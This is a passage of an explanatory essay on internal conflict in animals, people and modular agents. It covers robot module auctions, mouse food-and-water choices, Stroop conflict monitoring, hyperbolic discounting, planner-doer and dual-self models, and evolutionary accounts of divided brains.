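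The test slightly favoured this design, because the arbitrator trained on the same score that the experimenters used to compare the designs. Somebody also still had to compare food with danger when setting the arbitrator's reward, which made eating worth twice as much as a step in safety. Because the arbitrator can only choose which part to follow, it would never find a compromise like the watery fruit.

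### When a part gains by exaggerating

A part can cause the same trouble without anyone rescaling it. If food is worth 4 and the danger is 3, an animal that weighs the two should eat and gain 1. But if its danger-sensing part signals 6, the animal flees and gains nothing. Having separate parts for food and danger is useful as long as their signals are accurate, but here the division makes the animal miss a meal.

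A part has an incentive to exaggerate only if the animal's choice affects the part's own reward and the part can adjust its report to get more of that reward. In Q-decomposition, the learning rule adjusts each report to match the rewards that follow, so a report of 6 for a danger of 3 should drift back towards 3. In an auction, a bid is an action, and the part will learn to bid whatever brings it the most reward. Shabadi and Mallik warn that their parts may therefore learn to overbid and suppress their competitors.

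If high bids carry no penalty, both parts should end up bidding the maximum. The robot breaks ties at random. An animal that did the same would eat half the time whether the danger was 3 or 6. Even if its parts sensed food and danger perfectly, that information would no longer affect what it did.

To keep parts from exaggerating their bids, Shabadi and Mallik charge for bids in proportion to their size. They tried charging only the winner and charging every bidder. If the charge is too high, the parts tend to stop bidding. In 1961 the economist William Vickrey described a different charge, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only what the runner-up bid. Suppose protection is worth 3 to the danger part and the food part bids 4. If the danger part bid 6, it would win, pay 4 and end up 1 worse off. If it bid 3, it would lose and pay nothing. Under this rule no part can gain by misreporting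 what an outcome is worth to it, as long as the parts measure their gains in the same units.

Natural selection should also discourage exaggeration, since an animal that keeps running away from good meals will leave fewer offspring. But a high report of danger isn't always an exaggeration. If an animal can't tell a harmless rustle from a deadly one, the average danger of a rustle may be high even though most rustles are harmless. The risk of exaggeration is greatest when a part learns during the animal's life from a reward that is a poor guide to the animal's welfare. A smoker's craving is an example, because nicotine can keep rewarding the habit while the smoke damages his lungs.

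### Mice choosing between food and water

Brains also have to settle conflicts between needs. In *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, Richman and colleagues (2023) gave mice that were both hungry and thirsty a free choice between food and water at equal distances. Some mice started with food and others with water. They then tended to repeat that choice many times before switching, and the timing of the switches looked random.

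Stanford's *Survival drives* explains why this surprised the researchers. If hunger and thirst acted directly on behaviour, a mouse would switch between eating and drinking as soon as one need outgrew the other, and it would get stuck when they were equal, but the mice did neither.

The team recorded individual neurons across the brain and found that their activity predicted a mouse's next choice before it was offered any options. The brain seemed to maintain a current goal, eating or drinking, that lasted from one choice to the next. In another experiment, while hungry mice were eating, the researchers used light to activate neurons that cause thirst. The mice sometimes switched to water and sometimes kept eating, although the level of stimulated thirst was the same each time.

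A mathematical model of how mice switch between eating and drinking describes a state that moves at random over an "energy landscape" shaped by the animal's needs. The state is like a ball in a tray with two hollows, one for eating and one for drinking. Random activity shakes the tray, and the ball stays in one hollow until a chance series of shakes carries it into the other. Needs change the shape of the tray, so extra thirst makes a switch to drinking more likely without forcing it. The model predicted the mice's behaviour and their neural activity, including the activity before a switch and the response to stimulated thirst.

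Suppose a mouse has a 1 in 16 chance of switching to water after each bite of food and a 1 in 8 chance of switching back after each sip. It will take an average of 16 bites in a row, then eight sips, so it will choose food two thirds of the time. Its needs can control how often it eats and drinks in the long run, even though its next choice is partly luck.

Persistence can also save a lot of effort. If food and water are 20 steps apart and a mouthful takes as long as a step, an animal that switches after every mouthful spends 20 out of every 21 moments walking. If it takes 20 mouthfuls before switching, it spends only half its time walking. Shabadi and Mallik similarly let the winning part control the robot for several steps, and they report that the robot may do worse if it switches too often.

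These results are good evidence that a mouse doesn't simply act on its greater need at every moment, but its brain may still compare the two needs. A brain that compared them but added some noise and a bonus for whatever the mouse was already doing could also produce long bouts with irregular switches. Random switching also may not be the best solution, since a mouse that could predict how thirsty it would be in ten minutes might time its switches better.

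### Hunger against pain and fear

An animal can postpone eating and drinking, but it may have to respond immediately to an injury or a predator. The Transmitter's *Should I stay (and eat) or should I go?* describes experiments on the neurons in the hypothalamus that drive hunger. In 2018 Nicholas Betley and his team showed that hungry mice spent less time than other mice licking a chemically inflamed paw. Activating about 300 hunger neurons that connect to a region involved in pain almost completely stopped this long-lasting pain. Hunger did not change the animals' reaction to brief pain from heat or pressure. Instead, the brief pain suppressed their appetite.

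This difference could be useful. Betley points out that an animal whose injury takes months to heal can't stay in its nest the whole time. But a fresh burn needs an immediate response, and delaying a meal by a few seconds does very little harm.

Fear is less well understood. Betley's team didn't find a place in the brain where hunger directly suppresses it. In unpublished work, mice that smelled a predator looked for food first only when the researchers activated enough of their hunger neurons, and the number required varied between mice. For anxiety, Henning Fenselau's team did find a brain region where active hunger neurons strengthened hunger signals and weakened the anxiety signals arriving from elsewhere.

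Hunger seems to turn down some competing signals before any final comparison, so these circuits don't work like an auction in which each part sends its bid to a neutral arbitrator. This suppression could be a good way to set priorities, but it might also let one part override others at the animal's expense. To tell which it is, we would have to know whether animals do better with the suppression than without it. A hungry mouse with a sore paw probably does, but this is less clear for one that ignores a nearby rat.

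### Sharing control between parts

A brain could also give several parts some control at once. *Neural Policy Composition from Free Energy Minimization* (Rossi, Centorrino and colleagues, 2025) models how this might work. Each part supplies a policy, a set of probabilities for the available actions. The agent mixes these policies, giving each a weight. Neuroscientists call the process that sets the weights gating.

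In the model, the best weights minimise

$$F(w)-\varepsilon H(w).$$

The first term, $F(w)$, measures how far the agent's expected behaviour is from what the task requires. The second term rewards the agent for spreading weight evenly among its parts, since $H$ is the entropy of the weights and is highest when they are all equal. The number $\varepsilon$ sets the strength of this reward. Rossi and colleagues show that the whole expression is a form of free energy, a quantity that some neuroscientists think brains minimise.

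The solution is a rule called softmax. If two parts have scores of 4 and 3, their weights are proportional to $e^{4/\varepsilon}$ and $e^{3/\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon=1$, the first part gets about 73% of the control. With $\varepsilon=0.25$ it gets about 98%, which is close to letting the strongest part win, and with $\varepsilon=5$ it gets about 55%. In the full model the scores also depend on the current weights, but Rossi and colleagues prove that the weights still settle at the best solution from any starting point. They also describe a network of neurons that could do this calculation.

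Mixing policies differs from adding action values. If the food part always goes left and the water part always goes right, a mixture of the two sometimes goes left and sometimes goes right. It never goes straight ahead to the fruit, because neither part ever does.

Rossi and colleagues tested the model on simulated flocks and on people choosing between options with uncertain payoffs. In the flocks, it combined the urges to keep apart, move in the same direction and stay together, and reproduced familiar flocking patterns. It also explained the people's choices better than several established models. It hasn't yet been tested on a conflict like hunger against fear. The mathematics also doesn't show that an agent benefits from keeping several parts active, because the objective includes an entropy term that rewards doing so, and the softmax rule disappears without that term.

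### Conflict as a signal for more control

In 2001 the psychologist Matthew Botvinick and colleagues proposed that the brain makes use of disagreement between parts. According to their theory of conflict monitoring, a region called the anterior cingulate cortex detects when incompatible responses are active at the same time. Its signal prompts other regions to exert more control, for instance by focusing attention on the task.

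Psychologists often study these disagreements with the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a word's ink. If the word "red" is printed in green, the right answer is "green", but reading is such a strong habit that "red" also comes to mind. Botvinick and his colleagues measured conflict by multiplying the activities of the two responses by each other and by the strength of the inhibition between them. If "green" has an activity of 0.8 and "red" has 0.1, the product of the activities is 0.08. If both are at 0.5, it is 0.25. Conflict is highest when both responses are strong and zero when either is inactive. High conflict on one trial makes people attend more closely to the ink on the next, which weakens the influence of the word.

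The theory explained a finding that Gabriele Gratton and colleagues published in 1992. They asked people to respond to the middle letter in a row and ignore the letters on either side. Conflicting letters slowed people down, but less so when the previous trial had also contained a conflict.

An invented example shows why such a signal could be useful. Suppose that concentrating harder uses 2 units of effort, and that on one trial in five it prevents a mistake as bad as losing 5 units. Concentrating on every trial uses 2 units per trial and prevents an average loss of 1, so it isn't worthwhile. But if conflict identifies the dangerous trials early enough, a person can concentrate only on those. She then gains 3 units on a fifth of the trials, or an average of 0.6 per trial overall.

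This is the most promising case for conflict that is useful in itself, but it depends on what we imagine removing. If the printed word no longer prompted an answer, people would name the ink color faster and wouldn't need a warning. If the correct answer were missing instead, the conflict would also disappear, but people would say "red" without noticing the mistake. Similarly, when the two guides point down different paths, their disagreement gives the party a reason to stop and check the route. Sending one guide home would end the disagreement without making the other guide right.

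Disagreement is useful because of the information it carries, but an undivided agent might have that information too. A single process that estimated the value of each path could also track how uncertain its estimates were, and check the route whenever the estimates were too close together.

The Stroop task also differs greatly from a conflict between desires. Someone doing the task has only one aim, to name the ink colour as instructed, so extra control means paying more attention to the ink. A teacher who wants both to leave his job and to stay has no such instruction. The conflict may prompt him to think harder, but it doesn't determine which desire he should favour.

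### Rival explanations

Some psychologists doubt that conflict causes the improvement. In 2003 Ulrich Mayr and colleagues reported that it appeared only when people saw exactly the same display twice in a row, which suggests they were benefiting from a recent memory. Others have argued that people learn which distracting letters or words tend to go with which answers. Later experimenters removed these repetitions and regularities from their tasks and often still found an improvement, though usually a smaller one. So memory and learning probably account for only part of the original effect.

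Researchers also disagree about what drives activity in the anterior cingulate cortex. William Alexander and Joshua Brown argued in 2011 that the region predicts the results of actions and responds when those predictions fail. On their account, it is more active on trials with conflict because outcomes are harder to predict. Jack Grinband and colleagues argued the same year that its activity mainly reflects how long a person spends on a trial.

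Studies of patients with brain damage have produced mixed results on whether the anterior cingulate cortex is needed to adjust behavior after conflict. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah reported in 2005 that four patients with damage to this region still adjusted normally. Sameer Sheth and colleagues reported in 2012 that patients no longer made this adjustment after surgeons destroyed part of the region to treat obsessive-compulsive disorder.

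In 2013, Botvinick, Amitai Shenhav and Jonathan Cohen published a broader theory, in which the region estimates how much control is worth exerting, given the likely reward and the effort involved. Conflict is only one source of evidence for that estimate. This gives conflict a smaller role than the 2001 theory did, but it fits the mixed evidence better. It is well established that people adjust after difficult trials, but much less certain that they are responding to conflict itself.

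### What conflict costs

The delay caused by conflict is easy to measure. When J. Ridley Stroop introduced his task in 1935, students took an average of 63 seconds to name the colours of 100 squares and 110 seconds to name the ink colours of 100 words that spelled out other colours. Any gain from monitoring conflict doesn't come close to making up for this delay, and people would be faster if the words didn't interfere.

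Dithering can waste more effort. Muraven (2017), in *Goal Conflict in Designing an Autonomous Artificial System*, describes an agent that makes progress towards one goal, falls behind on another, and then undoes its progress to catch up. He accepts that conflicting goals can paralyse or distract an agent. But he thinks artificial agents should have several independent goals, because rival goals would interrupt an agent's obsessive pursuit of any one of them. The other goals would also limit the damage if a designer specified one badly.

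Muraven bases this on research into how people manage their goals, and he doesn't test it on artificial agents. Interruption doesn't require separate goals, since an animal with a single reward will also stop eating when food becomes worth less to it than water. Other goals can limit the damage from a badly specified one only if the arbitration rule allows it. If the badly specified goal has the largest rewards, an agent that adds up its values may follow that goal almost all the time.

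Conflict between long-term goals is also associated with distress. In 1988 Robert Emmons and Laura King asked people to list what they were typically trying to do and to rate how much these aims interfered with one another. People with more conflict reported more negative feelings and more physical complaints. They also spent more time thinking about the conflicting aims and less time acting on them. In 2017 Joanna Gray and colleagues combined the results of many such studies and again found that people with more conflict tended to be more distressed.

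These are correlations, and unhappiness may make people see more conflict in their lives. An experiment that Frenk van Harreveld and colleagues published in 2009 gives a better idea of when the discomfort arises. People with mixed feelings about an issue became more physically aroused when they had to commit to one side, but their mixed feelings caused much less tension when they didn't have to choose.

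A brief conflict can do more good than harm if it makes someone check the ink or the map. Conflict is harder to justify for a teacher who has lain awake for two years over whether to leave his job. He has long known that the decision is difficult, and unless he is still learning something about the two jobs, another sleepless night won't help him choose.

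## Conflict between present and future rewards

An animal that is both hungry and thirsty has conflicting desires at the same moment. A person's desires can also conflict over time, as when she makes a plan and later prefers to break it although she has learned nothing new. Economists call this change a preference reversal.

Suppose a woman values a reward of amount $A$ after a delay of $D$ days at

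$$V=\frac{A}{1+D}.$$

Fifty pounds now is worth 50 to her and 100 pounds in two days is worth about 33.3, so she takes the 50. Ten days earlier, the same rewards are ten and twelve days away. The 50 is worth $50/11\approx4.5$ and the 100 is worth $100/13\approx7.7$, so she prefers to wait for the 100. Her preference changes when the smaller reward is one day away and both are worth 25.

This pattern is called hyperbolic discounting. Her first day of waiting halves the value of a reward, but extending a delay from ten days to eleven reduces it by only a twelfth. Real people are usually far more patient than this formula implies, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. Under the standard alternative, exponential discounting, every day of delay reduces the value by the same proportion. If she discounted by 20% a day, the 100 would be worth 64 to her when the 50 was due. Ten days earlier, the 100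 would be worth about 6.9 and the 50 about 5.4. Each extra day of delay would shrink both values by the same factor, so their order could never change.

Her reversal looks like a defect because it defeats her plan even though she can foresee it. It also exposes her to a money pump, since she would pay in advance to exchange the 50 for the 100 and pay again on the day to change back.

A predictable change in preference isn't always a mistake. In *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, Shefrin and Thaler (1978) imagine a man who prefers fish at three in the afternoon and meat at dinner. If he shops at three, his preferences alone don't determine which he should buy. They contrast him with someone who always orders too much in restaurants because he arrives hungry and smells the kitchen. This second man regards his later preference as a bias, so it would be sensible for him to phone in his order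 at three. The reversal is therefore a defect only if the earlier preference should take priority over the later one.

It is also uncertain how common these reversals are. In one study, most people said they would rather have a $100 cheque now than a $200 cheque they couldn't cash for two years. The same people did not prefer $100 in six years to $200 in eight. That fits the hyperbolic pattern, but the study did not test whether their preferences changed after six years. In a representative sample of 413 Danish adults, Andersen and Lau found an average discount rate of 9% and no economically significant evidence that the rate varied with delay.

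### Ainslie's bargain between successive selves

The psychiatrist George Ainslie based a theory of the will on hyperbolic discounting. *Breakdown of Will*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains that standard utility theory assumes exponential discounting, which seems to leave the will with no role. If preferences never reversed, a person would have no temptations to resist. Ainslie argues that hyperbolic discounting instead creates "limited warfare among successive motivational states".

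On the day of the choice, the woman wants the 50 now, but she also wants her later selves to wait for the larger reward whenever the choice comes up again. Each later self will feel the same way about its own 50. These selves can't make a binding agreement, but each can treat its own choice as evidence of what the others will do. If she gives in today, she has less reason to expect that she will wait next time.

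Suppose she faces the same choice seven times, three days apart, and believes that today's choice will set the pattern for all seven. The discounted values add up to about 84.2 if she always takes the 50 and 86.4 if she always waits. Waiting is therefore worth slightly more to her over the whole series, even though the 50 is worth much more when she considers today's choice alone. She can resist the 50 without changing how she discounts.

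Shefrin and Thaler describe this as a private side bet. One doughnut makes almost no difference to a dieter's weight, so each one seems worth eating. But if he believes that breaking his rule against doughnuts once will destroy it, he weighs today's doughnut against the weight he would gain from a lifetime of them. They add that the bet works only if restraint becomes easier with practice and the habit is easy to break. Otherwise he could eat one doughnut and start again tomorrow.

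The side bet explains why people care about small lapses, but describing it as bargaining may add little. A single agent can notice that her choice today predicts her choices next month, just as a driver who skips one car service might predict that he will skip the next. Her past selves also can't reward her for keeping a bargain or punish her for breaking it. Ainslie (2012) concedes in *The Subjective Experience of Intertemporal Bargaining* that his hypothesis goes beyond documented fact and that we experience ourselves as basically unitary.

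### A planner and many doers

In Ainslie's account, a person's selves are equals who take turns. Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin instead put one part of the person in charge of the others, in a model they set out in their 1978 paper and published in 1981. They compare a person to a firm whose owner has to get employees to act in the firm's interest.

Their model has one planner and a separate "doer" for each period of life. Each doer wants only to consume as much as possible in its own period. If nothing restrained the first doer, it would borrow against the person's whole future income and spend everything. The planner cares about the satisfaction of all the doers. It moves first and knows how each doer will respond, but only the doers can consume.

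The planner can impose a rule, such as a pension that releases a fixed sum each year, or it can make the doer feel guilty about spending. Guilt reduces the doer's desire to consume more, but also its enjoyment of what it does consume. Suppose a person has 100 to spend over two periods, a doer's satisfaction is the square root of what it spends, and guilt subtracts a fixed amount of satisfaction per unit spent. The planner wants the largest total satisfaction across both periods.

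| Control | First doer spends | Second doer spends | Total satisfaction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 100 | 0 | 10.0 |
| Guilt | 20 | 80 | 11.2 |
| Rule | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |

With guilt, the best plan leaves only 20 for the first period, because the first doer would enjoy its money only half as much as the second doer would. The rule does better because neither doer feels guilty.

This explains why people pay to restrict their options. In standard theory, a consumer can't gain from having fewer choices, yet people once put money in Christmas savings clubs that paid no interest and made it hard to withdraw. Rules are inflexible, though, and somebody has to enforce them. Shefrin and Thaler compare this to a bank that could judge borrowers more accurately by interviewing them but uses a scoring formula because it doesn't trust its employees' judgement.

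In the scientific background to Thaler's economics prize, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) discussed this work and described self-control problems as stopping people from carrying out their best plans even when they can work those plans out. The hiker with her rucksack has a different problem, because she can't work out which selection is best.

The model assumes that people have a short-sighted doer without explaining why, and it also assumes that the planner is right. Shefrin and Thaler begin with a remark by the political theorist Donald McIntosh, who thought self-control was paradoxical unless the mind contained more than one partly independent "energy system". They work out the consequences of his view, but the fact that people buy pensions doesn't show that it is correct.

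### The dual-self model

In *A Dual-Self Model of Impulse Control*, Fudenberg and Levine (2006) defined the cost of self-control more precisely. In their model, a patient long-run self faces a series of short-run selves, each of which lives for one period and ignores everything after it. All the selves value outcomes within a period the same way, so they differ only in whether they care about the future.

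In each period the long-run self moves first. It can change what the short-run self wants, but doing so reduces the satisfaction of both. The short-run self then sees this change and chooses the action it now prefers. Both selves have the same information, so the long-run self can predict that choice. In the simplest version, the reduction is proportional to the immediate satisfaction the person gives up by not taking the most tempting option.

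Suppose that resisting an immediate reward subtracts the satisfaction forgone from the value of waiting, and that each period's delay multiplies value by 0.9. One unit now is worth 1. Two units next period are worth 1.8, but resisting the immediate unit reduces this to 0.8, so the person takes the single unit. If she chooses a period in advance, she has no immediate reward to resist. One unit next period is then worth 0.9, and two units the period after are worth 1.62, so she chooses the larger reward. She reverses her preference even though the long-run self discounts exponentially.

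The model also predicts how temptation affects saving. With a particular utility function (the logarithm of consumption), the best fraction of wealth to save each period is

$$\frac{\delta}{1+\gamma(1-\delta)},$$

where $\delta$ is the discount factor and $\gamma$ is the strength of the control cost. If $\delta$ is 0.9, a person with no control cost saves 90% of her wealth each period, and one with $\gamma=1$ saves about 82%. She can avoid the loss by deciding how much to spend while she is at the bank, where nothing tempts her, and carrying only that much cash to the nightclub. If she then unexpectedly wins a small sum at the nightclub, she spends all of it.

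The predictions of a model with short-run selves depend heavily on how long a period lasts. If it lasts a day, a cake that arrives in an hour is as tempting as one on the table, but if it lasts a minute, the later cake isn't tempting at all. In *Variable-Lived Short-Run Selves*, a 2009 presentation, Fudenberg and Levine acknowledged that short-run selves with a fixed horizon can't explain strong evidence that the effect of delay is continuous, and they proposed selves that live for a random length of time. In *Timing and Self‐Control* (2012), they also showed that the excessive sensitivity to timing disappears if the short-run self isn't completely short-sighted.

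Fudenberg and Levine proved that their game always has the same solution as a single decision problem in which the cost of control is subtracted, so they say the model can describe one self with two interacting subsystems. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer had already described a single chooser who is made worse off by temptation and therefore prefers to have fewer options. The two accounts agree on a range of choices, so observing those choices can't show whether there are two selves. Ericson and Laibson point out that people can also favour immediate experiences without wanting to restrict their options or being inconsistent over time.

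### When only the doer knows how strong a desire is

A planner who knew everything could tell the doer exactly what to do. *The Brain as a Hierarchical Organization* (Brocas and Carrillo, 2008) examines a planner who lacks information that the doer has. The planner is a forward-looking system that cares about both periods of a two-period life. The doer in each period is a short-sighted system that cares only about consuming and avoiding work then. Only the doer knows how much it would enjoy consuming.

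The planner first decides which combinations of consumption and work to allow, and the short-sighted system then picks the one it prefers. If the planner knew how strong the desire was, it would allow more consumption when the desire was strong. It would also require as much work as possible in the first period, however strong the desire was, because savings earn interest.

An invented example, simpler than their model, shows why this fails when the desire is private. Each hour of work earns one unit to consume or save, and no one can work more than 60 hours. Consuming $c$ units gives enjoyment of $10\sqrt c$ if the desire is mild and $20\sqrt c$ if it is strong, and the two are equally likely. Each hour of work subtracts 1 from enjoyment. The planner counts each unit saved as worth 1.25 later, but the doer doesn't care about savings.

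If the planner knew how strong the doer's desire was, it would allow 16 units of consumption for a mild desire and 64 for a strong one, with 60 hours of work either way. If it had to ask, a doer with a mild desire would claim a strong one to get four times as much for the same work. The planner can set one level of consumption regardless of what the doer claims, or it can offer a choice in which consuming more requires more work today.

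| Planner's method | Mild desire: units, hours | Strong desire: units, hours | Planner's average result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Knows the desire | 16, 60 | 64, 60 | 65 |
| One fixed order | 36, 60 | 36, 60 | 60 |
| Offers a choice | 25, 40 | 49, 60 | 61.25 |

A doer with a strong desire gains 80 by working 60 hours but only 60 by working 40, so it works longer. A doer with a mild desire gains 10 either way, so it has no reason to lie about its desire. No menu that leaves the choice to the doer gives the planner a higher average.

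The planner therefore does best by accepting some choices it would have overruled if it had known more. By the planner's standards, the doer with the mild desire consumes too much and works too little, while the doer with the strong desire consumes too little. Controlling the doer more tightly with a fixed order would give worse results on average. In a working-paper version of *The Brain as a Hierarchical Organization*, Brocas and Carrillo state the general rule as "work more today if you want to consume more today". Someone follows a similar rule when she allows herself a good dinner only after a long day at her desk.

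The published paper reports that private information and different time horizons together also produce decreasing impatience, the hyperbolic pattern. It adds a third conflict, in which the short-sighted system produces a stronger desire for a reward than the reward's true value warrants, and finds that the planner should then cap consumption.

This is the clearest case so far of a good reason for imperfect self-control, but it doesn't show that the conflict is useful. If the doer cared about savings as much as the planner did, it would report its desires honestly and the planner's average would rise from 61.25 to 65. The compromise is the best response to two problems that the model takes for granted. In slides from 2005, Brocas and Carrillo present the conflict and the limited information as grounded in neuroscience, but list the hierarchy, and the assumption that the short-sighted system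 holds the private information, as modelling choices with "no evidence yet".

### Looking for two systems in the brain

Both of these later models draw on a brain-imaging study that Samuel McClure and colleagues published in 2004. They scanned people choosing between a smaller gift voucher sooner and a larger one later. Some regions, including the ventral striatum and parts of the medial prefrontal cortex, were more active when one of the options was available immediately. Parts of the lateral prefrontal and parietal cortex were active whatever the delays. When the choice included an immediate voucher, people who chose to wait had relatively more activity in these regions. The researchers concluded that separate systems value immediate and delayed rewards.

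A single system could produce much of the same pattern. People usually value a voucher more if it comes today, so a brain region that tracked the value of any reward would also be more active when an immediate one was available. To tell the explanations apart, an experimenter has to vary the amount and the delay separately and estimate how much each person values each delayed reward.

In 2007, Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher had people choose between $20 immediately and larger sums after delays of up to six months, and used the choices to measure how steeply each person discounted future rewards. Activity in the ventral striatum, medial prefrontal cortex and posterior cingulate cortex rose and fell with the value each person placed on the delayed reward. If these regions responded only to immediate rewards, their activity should not have changed with the value of a reward months away.

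In 2010 Kable and Glimcher compared choices that included an immediate reward with choices in which both rewards were delayed. The same brain regions tracked value in both cases, and their activity didn't depend on whether a reward was immediate. People also didn't reliably reverse their preferences as the hyperbolic formula predicts. They seemed to discount later rewards relative to the soonest one on offer, even if that one was still weeks away. These findings fit poorly with both Ainslie's account and the two-system view.

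Another experiment that year gives some support to the idea of a separate control process. Bernd Figner and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disrupt the left lateral prefrontal cortex. People then chose immediate rewards more often, but they rated the rewards much as before, and their choices between two delayed rewards didn't change. So this region seems to help people act on their valuations without supplying competing ones.

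Shefrin (2025) describes the planner-doer model as the first formal economic model with two systems, and argues that the evidence favours the behavioural approach over a game-theoretic one. He helped invent the model, so he isn't a neutral judge. A model can also predict saving well even if no part of the brain corresponds to its planner. The imaging evidence counts most heavily against the claim that one system values only the present and another handles the future, but several processes could still contribute to a single valuation.

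### How a reversal could once have paid

An animal with one aim and no opposing parts can also reverse its preferences. In *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* (2005), Dasgupta and Maskin imagine a blackbird that can watch either a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush. The blackberries contain more calories but will probably ripen later. Either crop might ripen early, and a flock of crows might eat it at any moment.

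Suppose the raspberries are worth 100 and should ripen in four hours, and the blackberries are worth 150 and should ripen in eight. Seen from the start, each crop has a 10% chance of ripening in any given hour before it is due. The crows arrive at a steady rate that gives a crop about an 82% chance of surviving each hour. These invented numbers, put into Dasgupta and Maskin's formula, give the following expected values as long as nothing has ripened or disappeared:

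| Hours passed | Raspberries | Blackberries |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 54.5 | 65.9 |
| 2 | 70.9 | 76.8 |
| 3.5 | 90.8 | 87.2 |

At the start, the blackberries are the better choice because they have a good chance of ripening early. As time passes without that happening, this advantage shrinks. The same is true of the raspberries, but they are nearly due anyway and less is at stake. Soon after the third hour, the bird does better to switch. It has learned something from the wait, and it wouldn't want to prevent itself from switching even if it could.

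This account explains why preferences reverse as a reward approaches, which two similar accounts don't. The biologist Peter Sozou proposed in 1998 that animals don't know how likely a reward is to disappear, which can make them more patient about two distant rewards than about two near ones. But Dasgupta and Maskin point out that this predicts the wrong change as a reward approaches. The longer the reward survives, the safer it seems, so the animal should become more willing to wait. In the second account, the risk of losing a reward declines over time. That risk would affect both options equally during the wait, so there would be no reversal.

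The bird's urge can lead to a bad choice when the timing is unusual. If neither reward could come early, a bird that started out preferring the larger one would have no reason to switch. Dasgupta and Maskin assume that animals can't directly observe how uncertain the timing is, so they have evolved urges that suit the average case. In the laboratory, where an experimenter fixes the delays, the same urges can make them switch to the smaller reward when they would do better to wait.

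In experiments, pigeons pecked one of two keys to choose between a small, early meal and a larger, later one. They could change their choice until the small meal arrived, unless they pecked a third key that removed this option. Few birds used the third key often at first, but many of those that had often switched to the small meal eventually learned to peck the third key and wait for the larger meal. A pigeon can therefore commit itself without a complex ability to plan, if it learns from experience which pecks lead to more food.

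Dasgupta and Maskin acknowledge that the explanation leaves open why a bird that can learn that its urge is misleading doesn't also learn to switch the urge off. They suggest that this may be too difficult physiologically, or that commitment is a good enough substitute. They also note that the result depends on how the uncertainty is distributed. If only the smaller reward could arrive early, waiting in vain would make that reward less attractive, and the bird would have no new reason to switch to it.

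In 2009 the economist Nick Netzer offered an evolutionary explanation that doesn't require the preference reversal to benefit the animal. He assumed that evolution guides animals through feelings of satisfaction, which can register only a limited number of differences. Natural selection should then make these feelings most sensitive where sensitivity most improves choices.

In a much simpler case than Netzer's model, suppose an animal can feel only ten levels of satisfaction and spends most of its life choosing between meals within reach. It may do better by using most of those levels to distinguish between nearby meals, even if this leaves few for larger consequences next season. Its feelings would then exaggerate the importance of nearby meals relative to what matters for its offspring. In Netzer's model, this general kind of adaptation produces conflicts between short-run and long-run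 interests and inconsistent choices over time, even though selection acts on a single measure of success.

If Netzer is right, the inconsistency is a by-product of the best available set of feelings, whereas Dasgupta and Maskin's blackbird does better by reversing its choice. Dasgupta and Maskin's explanation predicts little reversal in a species whose larger, later rewards never come early, while Netzer's gives no special role to early arrival. Dasgupta and Maskin say that a proper test would examine the decisions a species typically faces, and that scientists have studied such reversals closely in only a few animals, mainly pigeons, starlings and humans.

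## Why evolution might preserve internal conflict

The blackbird that gives up on its blackberries is solving one particular problem, so an explanation based on it covers only conflicts of that kind. Bisin and Iantchev looked for an explanation that would hold whatever an animal had to decide. They argue that the genes that build a brain mutate, that most mutations that matter are harmful, and that a brain with loosely connected parts may keep working when one part is damaged.

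### A spare adviser

One comparison is between two designs with three modules each. In the divided design, two advisory modules each recommend an action. The third module favours an action of its own but can only choose between the two recommendations, so it picks the one closer to the action it favours. In the unified design, every module connects to every other, and together they produce a single action.

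Suppose a squirrel does best if it forages for six hours a day, and every undamaged module favours six. Each mutation makes one module favour an extra hour. In the unified design, each mutation also makes the squirrel forage for an extra hour, because every module affects the result.

| Mutations | Adviser A | Adviser B | Third module | Divided squirrel | Unified squirrel |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
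| None | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| One in A | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Two in A | 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| One in A, one in the third | 7 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| One in A, one in B | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

The first mutation has no effect on the divided squirrel's behaviour. If it hits adviser A, the third module still favours six and follows adviser B. If it hits the third module, both advisers still recommend six, so six is the only option. A second mutation does harm only if it hits a different module from the first, which happens two times in three if all modules are equally likely to mutate.

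Offspring inherit these mutations. Occasionally a reversal moves a module back towards the best action. To follow a whole population, Bisin and Iantchev classify animals by age and by the number of mutations in each module, and write

$$N_{t+1}=A\,N_t.$$

Here $N_t$ lists how many animals of each kind there are at time $t$, and the matrix $A$ gives how many of each kind they add to the next period by surviving and breeding. Every entry in the divided design's matrix is at least as large as the matching entry for the unified design, and some are larger, because some mutations that reduce survival or fertility in the unified design are harmless in the divided one. A standard theorem about such matrices implies that the divided population has a higher long-run growth factor. This result, the paper's first proposition, holds even if the two designs use the same amount of energy.

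The result depends on mutations sometimes reversing. A divided lineage can pick up a harmless mutation and later lose it without having left fewer offspring in between. If mutations never reversed, the long-run growth factor would be the same for both designs, because undamaged animals could never regain the descendants they lost to mutation.

The advantage can be very small. In the paper's numerical example, an undamaged animal leaves 1.03 offspring, each mutation that affects behaviour reduces this by 2%, and mutations and reversals each have a one in 10,000 chance per generation. If we give the unified design the same figures, the divided population grows only about 0.007% faster per generation. That would roughly double its relative size in 10,000 generations if the population were so large that luck didn't matter. In a small population, luck could easily outweigh the advantage. The biologist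 David Haig similarly said, in a lecture summarised in Azara Blog's *Genomic Conflict and the Divided Self* (2005), that random variation in the environment can matter more than weak selection.

Bisin and Iantchev report that in a stable environment, 63% of the divided population would have modules that favoured different actions, although hardly any would behave differently as a result. The 63% seems to be a mistake, because they calculated it from the matrix's left eigenvector, which measures how many descendants each kind of animal will eventually contribute. The right eigenvector, which gives each kind's share of the population, yields about 47%. In about a third of those animals, only the third module has mutated, so the advising modules still favour the same action.

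In a stable environment, then, the conflict is a by-product of having a backup. An aircraft carries a spare altimeter in case one fails. If the two show different heights, one has failed, and repairing it would remove the mismatch and lose nothing. The conflict in this model also differs from the conflict between hunger and thirst, because both advisers originally gave the same recommendation and one of them has gone wrong.

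### When the environment changes unnoticed

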